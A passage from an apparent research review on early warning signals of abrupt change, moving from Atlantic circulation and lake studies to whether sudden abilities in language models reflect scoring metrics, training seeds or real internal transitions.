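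Instruments have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004. For a longer record, the study used sea-surface temperatures from the northern North Atlantic between 1870 and 2020. It subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming, which is stronger towards the poles. In 50-year windows, both variance and autocorrelation rose clearly above their starting levels around 1970.

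To estimate a date from this, they assumed that the circulation is approaching a fold bifurcation, that it was in equilibrium before the approach began, and that the control parameter is moving towards its critical value at a constant rate. They didn't need to know what the control parameter is. They fitted the fold equation to the temperatures and extended the parameter's trend until it reached the critical value.

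Even if all of this is right, a warning is useful only for a short period. Their figures imply that a 50-year window can detect the rise in variance only from about 60 years before the critical point. In the last 20 years before that point, the average wait before chance fluctuations cause a collapse is shorter than the window.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) object to the modelling assumptions behind extrapolating tipping times from historical data. They also doubt that individual time series are reliable enough, and they identify problems with how the data were collected and compiled. The number of places with measurements has changed greatly since 1870, and compilers fill the gaps with estimates. Better coverage can therefore change the variance of a temperature record even if the ocean itself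 hasn't changed. They conclude that historical data can't reliably date a tipping point, even if one is approaching.

Climate models allow a partial check, because researchers can simulate a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation and then look for signals that preceded it. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found signals up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and their significance varied with latitude. In another simulated collapse, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the classical indicators depended on the period analyzed. They propose tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and by that measure they think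 the real circulation is on its way to tipping.

*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports declining stability in the eastern part of the same northern region, in both observations and climate models. The models match the observed signal only at levels of warming above the Paris Agreement's limits, which suggests that they overstate the circulation's stability.

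Lohmann (2026) is much more doubtful in *Predicting tipping points*. In several models, the strength of the circulation gives no warning before it collapses. Searches of a simulated collapse found as many regions where variability fell as regions where it rose, so someone who chooses the region afterwards can find a warning.

Lohmann also simulated the fold equation 10,000 times with a control parameter that moved quickly. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply before the system tipped, but only long after it had passed the bifurcation. The rise was much weaker when he measured it using sliding windows on single records, as one would have to in reality.

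He also describes a "catch-22". Warning signals are attractive because they need no detailed model of the system, but researchers need such a model to tell whether slowing down will be followed by a major or a minor change. His earlier paper, *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, gives the example of a simple model in which the circulation can shut down in two regions, one after the other. Different measurements then show different trends, and it is hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when.

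Climate models don't settle the dispute. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the current generation of models, but that the panel is less confident in this than it used to be. The case that the circulation is losing stability is worth taking seriously, but the case for a particular date is much weaker because it depends on the same disputed signal and on an assumed path for a control parameter that nobody has measured.

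### Nine lakes

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes think theory gives the best reason to expect slowing down in shallow lakes, and they describe two successes there. Sediments from one lake show nutrient levels flickering between clear-water and murky-water conditions years before the lake turned murky for good. In a Wisconsin lake, ecologists gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish, and variance and autocorrelation rose as the food web approached its shift.

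O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the indicators on ordinary monitoring data from nine lakes around the world. They first checked whether the abrupt changes were of the right type by looking for a break in the amount of plankton over time, a matching break in plankton plotted against temperature and nutrients, two distinct clusters of plankton levels, and signs that the change didn't simply reverse along the same path. Only 4 of the 18 series passed, with each lake contributing one series for plant plankton and one for animal plankton.

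They then ran the indicators on 44 series that led up to such a transition and 242 that did not. They chose the method of removing trends and seasons that gave the best predictions for the transitioning lakes, so the results should overstate the indicators' accuracy. The usual sliding-window method, applied to one yearly series at a time, classified only 29% correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The best approach combined several series from a lake and used a window that grew as new data came in. It was right 71% of the time on yearly data and 59% on monthly data, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with guessing.

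The test also included EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognize approaching transitions. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but gave false alarms for 80% of the series without one. Another version, which differed only in how its training data were scaled, detected 12% and gave false alarms for 23%, so it signaled a transition about twice as often when none was coming as when one was.

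These results are better evidence about everyday monitoring than about the theory, because a lake manager would face the same problems the study did. Half of the series covered 17 years or less before the transition or the end of the data. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification of the lakes a best guess, and they note that many kinds of plankton may never show the slowing down. They also used EWSNet without adapting it to each lake, although its developers recommend doing so.

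### Newer detectors

Learned detectors can do better if they use more knowledge of the system. Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, trained a neural network to predict how a system evolves, using only data from before the tipping point. They then checked whether its long-range forecasts obeyed a known physical law, such as the conservation of some quantity. The forecasts began to violate the law at the tipping point, because the network had no training data from beyond it. In a simple model of cloud cover, the researchers predicted the tipping point almost two and a half years ahead with an error of 10 days. The classical indicators were unreliable in the same systems. But the method needs a known law that the system obeys, and there is no obvious equivalent for a network learning arithmetic.

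Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, went back to the simplest indicator and changed the question. Near a bifurcation, variance should rise faster and faster. His method, TIPMOC, therefore fits two curves to the variance V as the control parameter u changes. One is a straight line. The other shoots up towards infinity at some future value u_c:

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

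The method refits both curves each time a new value of V is added. It raises an alarm if the second curve fits much better three times in a row, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The fitted u_c is then the forecast of where the bifurcation lies.

Masuda tested this method on simulated systems with several types of bifurcation, using 100 runs for each set-up. The method detected between 93% and 100% of the approaching bifurcations and gave no false alarms in 200 runs without one. In half of those 200 runs, the noise grew stronger, and Kendall's τ averaged 0.87, higher than for any of the systems approaching a bifurcation. Used alone, τ would therefore have given the strongest warning in runs where no bifurcation was approaching.

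The forecasts of the bifurcation's location were less accurate. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% fell within a tolerance of 10% of the distance from the starting point. The false alarm test was also fairly easy. In the runs with growing noise, the variance rose in a straight line, which is what the method's alternative curve describes. Noise that grew at an accelerating rate could be harder to tell from a bifurcation.

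TIPMOC also needs a lot of data, with 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of the control parameter. This is not unusual, since *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda, 2025) puts the ideal minimum at about 50 measurements per condition just to estimate a standard deviation. Masuda did not apply TIPMOC to real data, because there is still little experimental evidence that variance rises sharply near real tipping points as the theory predicts.

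### Standards for tests on AI models

Climate scientists can't test their methods on earlier collapses of the same kind, which is why Lohmann calls theirs a "zero-shot" prediction problem. AI researchers can train a small network hundreds of times with different seeds, so they can be held to a higher standard than climate scientists, who have only one ocean to study.

Researchers testing these signals in AI should report detections and false alarms together, over a range of thresholds, and count every run they started. To measure false alarms, they need enough runs in which the ability never appears, such as Howe's blocked runs. If an alarm never goes off in 20 such runs, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if the alarm detects 90% of jumps and 1 run in 20 leads to a jump, only a quarter of its alarms might be correct. Researchers would need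 about 60 such runs without a false alarm to be confident that at least half would be correct.

Some of the control runs should include fluctuations that could trigger a false alarm, because testing a warning signal only on uneventful runs shows little about its reliability. Masuda's growing noise has a counterpart in training, where changing the size of the training steps can make the loss fluctuate more even when no new ability is about to appear.

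Researchers should also choose the measured quantity, the window, the method of removing trends and the threshold on one set of runs, then test them on another. The lake results depended heavily on such choices, and a neural network has far more quantities to choose from than a lake. Researchers need to specify in advance which ability the alarm is meant to predict, because a network learns many things during a run, and an alarm that sounds often enough will always be followed by one of them.

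## Whether a sudden gain lies in the model or in the metric

Warning signals can only be tested on a real abrupt change, and a jump in a benchmark score may not reflect one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden gains seen in larger language models probably come from how researchers score the answers. Where they are right, the model was improving steadily, and no state lost its stability before the jump.

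### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Their argument has four premises:

1. As models grow, their loss on test data falls smoothly. To illustrate this, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. The model's chance p of producing a correct token therefore rises smoothly too. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p = exp(−loss).
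3. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and mistakes on different tokens are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^L.
4. A test with few questions can't register a low success rate. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%.

Suppose that an answer has 10 tokens, and that three models of increasing size have these chances of getting each token right:

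| Chance of a correct token, p | Exact-match accuracy, p^10 | Expected wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

Judged by accuracy, the smallest model can't do the task and the next one suddenly can. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would score zero about nine times out of ten. But as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the number of wrong tokens already falls from 5 to 3, while accuracy reaches only 3%.

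Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on different tokens aren't independent. Independence makes accuracy so low at first. If a model always got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, its accuracy would equal the per-token accuracy p and rise just as smoothly. Real answers probably lie somewhere in between, so only experiments can show how well p^L fits.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. The model gets full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise, so a small shift in probability between two options can change the score from zero to full marks. The Brier score changes more smoothly. It adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

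### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. Performance improved smoothly with size under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

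There are only four models, though, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so no metric can show how performance changed between those two sizes.

For other companies' models, the researchers had only published results. They used those from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, many of which come with several metrics. They reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, every reasonable metric should show them. But at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed a possible jump. In a hand-compiled catalogue of emergent abilities, jumps occurred under only 4 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of them. On a few tasks, the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grading but not under the Brier score. These results support the argument that the jumps come from the metrics, although part of the 92% may only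 reflect how often those two metrics are used.

Chance may also explain some of the reported jumps. More than 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give tens of thousands of combinations, and some of those curves will look abrupt by luck.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. Other networks improved steadily at recognizing handwritten characters, but showed a jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several images right in a row. This shows that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that this happened in the language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that nothing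 in their paper rules out emergent abilities in language models.

### Disputes over the criteria

Berti and colleagues think the BIG-Bench survey set its threshold for abruptness too high. The survey divided the total rise in score by the median step between neighbouring model sizes, and they report that it counted only values above 100. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the value is only 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump. This objection weakens the survey's count of 5 metrics out of 39, but the hand-compiled catalogue gives almost the same count without depending on the threshold.

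They also object to token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, yet it is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to judge whether a model can add, but a weaker reason to reject it as a sign of progress, since a measure of progress only has to track whether the model's digits are becoming more reliable.

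Finally, Berti and colleagues object to the charts, which plot the results with extra test questions on a logarithmic vertical axis. This makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest, and they ask how such a rise could fail to count as a jump. The gain is large, but the dispute is about whether a smooth trend can produce it.

Scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If accuracy is p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer, then −ln(accuracy) is the loss on the whole answer, which is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models. A power law in parameter count, fitted to the first two losses, predicts a loss of 0.34 for the largest model. That is an accuracy of about 72%, so a smooth formula comes close to the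 actual score.

The check is crude, because it treats all questions as equally hard and depends on the rounded figure of 1%. If the true figure was 0.5% or 1.5%, the prediction would be 81% or 63%. Still, it shows that the best-known example of a sudden gain in ability doesn't require a sudden change in the model.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make the most direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models and compared each model's scores with its loss on the training text rather than with its size. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese.

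Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of exam questions, and an English and a Chinese version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three models stayed at chance on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

To test whether the metric produced the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and then using the Brier score. The threshold appeared under both metrics. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they explain that this isn't progress on the task, because a model can improve its score without using the question. Each question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always picks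 A with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 therefore indicate knowledge.

They suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves have the same explanation. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown. This result depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

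The threshold is good evidence that a smoother metric doesn't always remove a sudden start. But Du and colleagues rescored only the multiple-choice exams. They used exact match for the maths problems, where the p^L argument applies most directly because the answers are longer. The result is also more a bend than a jump, since scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2.

Developers can forecast loss fairly well, so such a threshold would be useful to them, but only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. These stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks, so nobody could have found the threshold from those runs alone. The threshold of 2.2 also doesn't transfer to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

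Other evidence also suggests that some sudden gains lie in the model. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics by Wei, lead author of the 2022 definition, gives the example of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself bends sharply as models grow. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the share of biographies was below a critical level, the models memorized almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The threshold appeared in the loss on held-back data, which involves no all-or-nothing scoring.

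*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes the most relevant claim about warnings within a training run. It reports that several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Because the measures are continuous, the abruptness is hard to attribute to a strict metric, though a change in word length is very different from a new ability.

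Berti and colleagues cite Sun and Wang's analysis of two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size, but pooling so many different models could hide one. GPT-3 and LaMDA jumped in arithmetic at very different sizes, and averaging many model families with different thresholds would produce a gradual curve even if every family jumped. Random variation in training also complicates the comparison, because models of the same size that differ only in their seed can split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails.

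These studies suggest that the choice of metric explains some sudden gains but not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument works well for arithmetic with long answers, and less well for exam questions and memorized facts.

### Smooth but still hard to forecast

Wei also argues that exact match measures what users care about, so a jump in exact match is a real change in what the model is good for, even if every jump disappeared under a smoother metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is of no use to them even if it earns partial credit. Wei accepts that a smoother metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact match, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the metric argument doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities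 remain unpredictable.

A later paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), partly supports these critics. It uses five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to find out where predictability is lost. The analysis starts with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, this probability rose consistently with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.

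The next scoring step compares the correct option with the wrong ones. After it, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Then switching to the Brier score made almost no difference, and converting to plain accuracy weakened the correlations.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because the probabilities of the wrong options also change. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises one wrong option from 1% to 5%. The model has become better at predicting the correct text, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast its accuracy, a researcher would have to forecast the wrong options too. This significantly qualifies the 2023 case against emergence, which relied heavily on the Brier score, because a continuous metric can make a curve smoother without making it easier to predict.

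Prediction works a little better when the model writes out its answers. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to predict success on maths problems from models trained with less compute. A formula based on the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution stayed stable even when fitted to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. Formulas based on compute or model size became stable only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

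Yet all the methods predicted the largest model's success about equally well. To apply the finer measure to a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer must also forecast the probability.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined existing data on how task performance depends on loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

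### Sudden, unpredictable, or a transition

Much of the disagreement comes from using "emergent" for three separate claims. A gain is sudden if the score rises steeply along the chosen axis, which depends on the metric and the axis as well as the model. A gain is unpredictable if nobody can forecast it from earlier measurements, which may change as forecasting methods improve. A transition in the model is an abrupt reorganization of how the network works or how it is learning, and it doesn't depend on what anyone measures.

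A gain can have one of these properties without the others. In the ten-token example, accuracy rises suddenly, but anyone who tracks p could predict the rise, and the model undergoes no transition. A multiple-choice score can rise gradually and still be hard to predict, because it also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options. The copying skill in the Pythia models appeared suddenly during training, but at about the same point in all five models, so someone who had watched four of them could have estimated when it would appear in the fifth. A benchmark score can also rise smoothly while the model undergoes a real transition, if the benchmark averages over many skills that the model acquires at different times.

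Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable, and their 2023 experiments mainly concern sharpness. Wei puts more weight on prediction. He grants that the curve might be continuous if enough model sizes were tested, but points out that extending its flat part would still not show where the rise begins. Du and colleagues use loss instead of model size, defining an emergent ability as one that is absent at a higher loss and present at a lower one.

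None of these definitions requires a transition in the model. Krakauer and others, whose view Berti and colleagues adopt, say that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They want evidence of a new internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) likewise separates jumps caused by the metric from the formation of a new mechanism. It adds an intermediate case, in which the change is smooth in every finite model but approaches a sharp limit as models grow.

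Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, because he regards an ability as emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and not to its individual parts. Even if he is right, an ability that is emergent in this sense can still develop gradually.

Whether to expect critical slowing down depends on whether the model itself undergoes a transition. A sudden gain is at best a clue that it does. A warning would be useful because sudden gains are hard to predict, but that difficulty is no reason to expect a warning.

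### Consequences for warning signals

If the metric alone creates a jump, critical slowing down should be absent. The loss keeps falling at its usual pace and no stable state weakens, so the variance and autocorrelation of the loss should not rise. A researcher who included such jumps in a trial of warning signals would count the lack of a warning as a miss, even though the model itself had not changed abruptly.

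To avoid mistaking an effect of the metric for a change in the model, researchers can check each gain against a continuous measure before using it in a trial. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a way to do this for gains that appear as models get larger. Researchers rescore the benchmark with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, and fit a curve to the results from before the jump. They then use the curve to predict where the strict score will jump, and compare the prediction with where it actually jumped. If the continuous measure jumps as well, the strict metric isn't the cause.

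Indicators calculated from the accuracy score could also give a false alarm. Suppose p fluctuates by one percentage point between checkpoints throughout a run. With ten-token answers, this changes accuracy by 0.02 points when p is 0.5, but by 3.9 points when p is 0.9. Accuracy therefore swings about 200 times as widely, although the model is as stable as before.

Autocorrelation can rise too. On a test of 1,000 questions, with answers sampled at random each time, sampling noise accounts for about 96% of the variance in accuracy when p is 0.5 but only 13% when p is 0.9. If the fluctuations in p last for several checkpoints, accuracy becomes more autocorrelated as p rises because sampling noise hides less of their persistence. Variance and autocorrelation, the two classical indicators, would then both rise before a jump that involved no loss of stability. Researchers should therefore calculate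 them from the loss or another continuous quantity.

When a strict metric hides steady progress, a finer measurement gives better warning than any sign of instability. Sometimes running more attempts is enough. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 produced a working Firefox exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, so a test with ten attempts would probably have shown no ability. Partial credit also reveals gradual progress, and Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations depend on it.

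Evaluators can give partial credit only if they know what the parts of a task are. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can measure the height of each jump, but many real tasks require a model to get a whole chain of steps right, and evaluators may not know how to divide such a task into steps until a model has solved it.

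The metric argument doesn't explain grokking. In the clock-division experiment, the answer is a single symbol, so the metric doesn't require several tokens to be correct at once. The argument also assumes that the loss falls smoothly, but the loss on the held-out problems rose for a long time before the network generalized.

Even so, a gain that is abrupt in the loss may begin gradually inside the network. Windows on Theory describes experiments in which networks learned parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly, but the weights on the relevant inputs had been changing more gradually. Someone who knew which weights to watch could have anticipated the gain, whether or not the network slowed down.

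## Why identical training runs gain an ability at different times

The best-known charts of sudden abilities usually show one model of each size, because even one large training run is expensive. If developers repeated the runs with different seeds, an ability might appear at a different size, at a different training step, or not at all, so the threshold in such a chart is partly due to chance. To measure how much thresholds vary by chance, researchers have to train many copies of the same model with different seeds.

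### Hundreds of copies of a small model

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models on two tasks, with 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. For addition, they trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so a model could pass only if it had learned a procedure that works on longer numbers than it had seen.

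At many model sizes, some runs solved almost none of the longer problems and others solved many, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from near zero to a high value. Over the same sizes, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both mostly rose gradually.

When runs cluster into successes and failures, a gradual shift between the clusters can make the median run jump. If 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, the median run goes from failure to success, although the success rate rises by only 20 percentage points. Someone who trains one model per size may see a jump, a fairly smooth climb or a zigzag, depending on which cluster each model lands in. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the same task, some seeds produced a jump and others a nearly straight line.

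A strict metric doesn't explain the clusters. The researchers rescored the addition models with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, and the two clusters remained.

The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once the addition models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. An attention head is a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a chart with one model per size would probably have shown too high a minimum. Even 200 seeds can miss a rare success, because the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% if all 200 runs fail.

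Making a model larger doesn't always help. In the counting task, widening the network lowered the share of successful runs over part of the range, while the runs that succeeded kept getting better. The average score therefore fell and then rose again.

### Exam questions and grammar

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, using 80 different resets per mixture.

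When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At a 10% share, one cluster of these models stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing among four options. Above a 20% share, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or higher. With the larger model, all runs already scored around 25% or better at a 10% share.

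The distribution of loss on the exam questions also had more than one peak. For the smaller model at 10%, Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values departs from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave a p-value below 0.001. But the distribution of the models' overall training loss had only one smooth peak.

The ability these models gained is modest. A model that scores near 0% on four-option questions isn't giving valid answers, so the clusters mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that hadn't. The resets also left most of each network intact. The experiment is good evidence that chance can make otherwise identical runs diverge, but weaker evidence about how a model acquires new knowledge.

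Zhao and colleagues also trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different results. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the incorrect rule.

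In this task, the success rate could change sharply. The average score jumped from near 0% to about 80% when the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10%. The gradual shift seen in the addition task therefore does not occur in every task.

### Ten copies of each Pythia model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when an ability appears during training, using the ten public seeds for each of five Pythia model sizes. In one test, the prompt gave a string of numbers and then repeated it without the last number, which the model had to supply. The researchers counted the ability as present once the correct token was the model's most probable next token.

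All twenty runs with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at widely different steps. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The Pythia checkpoints are so sparse that a climb lasting several hundred steps would also look like a jump. Each test used only one prompt. When the researchers tried several prompts for the same task, a single model learned to answer them at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

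The spread in timing also depends on the task. All the Pythia models gained the simpler copying skill at the same point, so Howe concluded that public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual runs. Baherwani and colleagues also found that even small models learned early to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, while copying a longer string showed much more variation.

To find out what changed at the jump, they looked at attention patterns, the weights that each head gives to earlier tokens. In the last checkpoint without the ability, they replaced the attention patterns of some heads with those from the next checkpoint and left all other weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain in the right token's probability. For string copying, one of these heads focused on the previous token and another on the token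 to be copied.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the attention patterns and the ability appeared. The earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation. The measured effect may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 16 heads based on how much those heads helped on the same prompt. The method can't give a warning, because it needs a checkpoint from after the jump.

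A smaller experiment shows the same bottleneck. Each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits, and the network had to learn which ones. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever attention heads learned to attend to the inputs for another output bit. Networks with different seeds learned these inputs in different orders and at different times. A network whose attention was biased towards the right inputs from the start learned the task almost at once.

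### What kind of luck it is

Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each attention head searches for useful patterns separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) had described a similar effect in networks that learn parity. Some neurons happen to start with weights that make the relevant inputs easier to find, and a wider network contains more of these neurons. The researchers trained 50 networks for each combination of width and data size and found that extra width could partly make up for a lack of data.

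Suppose that each of a network's heads independently has a 2% chance of learning the required pattern. At least one head then learns it in about 15% of runs with 8 heads, half of runs with 34 heads, and 95% of runs with 150 heads. The chance of success rises gradually with size, but a chart with one run per size would probably show a jump somewhere. Real abilities often need several heads to work together, so this is only a rough approximation.

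However, networks do not have the same small chance of success at every step. If they did, about 7% of runs would succeed within a tenth of the median time. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) recorded how long networks took to learn parity in each of a million runs. They found no such early successes, though some runs took far longer than the median. The timing depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different training examples had similar loss curves.

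Much of the luck in the parity task is therefore settled before training begins, long before the loss shows any progress.

Seeds matter much less in some cases. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) studied grokking in small networks and ran each of ten settings with five seeds. In the median setting, the standard deviation of the grokking time was 8% of its average. By comparison, doubling the share of problems used for training made networks grok in about a quarter of the time.

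The order in which abilities appear can also vary less between runs than their timing does. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), runs with three different seeds typically learned the same hard task 300 to 3,600 steps apart, but every run learned easy tasks early and hard ones late.

### Spread across seeds as a signal

Rising variance among copies of a model might be a sign that an ability is about to appear, either later in training or at the next model size.

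But two clusters produce rising variance on their own. Suppose every run scores either 0.05 or 0.85, and a share q of the runs gets the higher score. Then

variance = q(1 − q) × 0.8²

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Variance across runs | Chance of at least one success in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.07 | 0.013 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.058 | 41% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.120 | 76% |
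| 50% | 0.45 | 0.160 | 97% |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.058 | Over 99% |

As the share of runs in one cluster rises from 2% to 50%, the variance across runs increases about 13-fold. This variance comes entirely from the distance between the clusters and the share of runs in each, so the increase does not involve critical slowing down.

The variance across runs is also less informative than a count of successes. It is the same when 10% of runs have succeeded as when 90% have, and it can't rise until at least one has succeeded. These limits also apply when runs are compared at a given step of training. If copies of a model jump at different times, the variance across them rises when the earliest ones jump. That may give a developer useful warning of jumps in the remaining runs, but not of the earliest jump.

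To look for a loss of stability, researchers could exclude the successful runs and check whether the failed ones drift apart. Results from Zhao and colleagues hint at something like this. With 5% exam questions, most of the smaller models had accuracy near 0%, but their losses fell into separate clusters. Such differences among failing runs are a more promising signal than the variance of their accuracy, although they may be unrelated to which runs are closer to success.

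The best evidence that spread across runs can reflect more than a mixture of successes and failures comes from *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained networks on addition in clock arithmetic, using 50 seeds for each combination of clock size and share of the addition table used for training. At the end of training, they measured how concentrated each network's internal activity was in a few directions. This concentration increases when the network finds an orderly solution.

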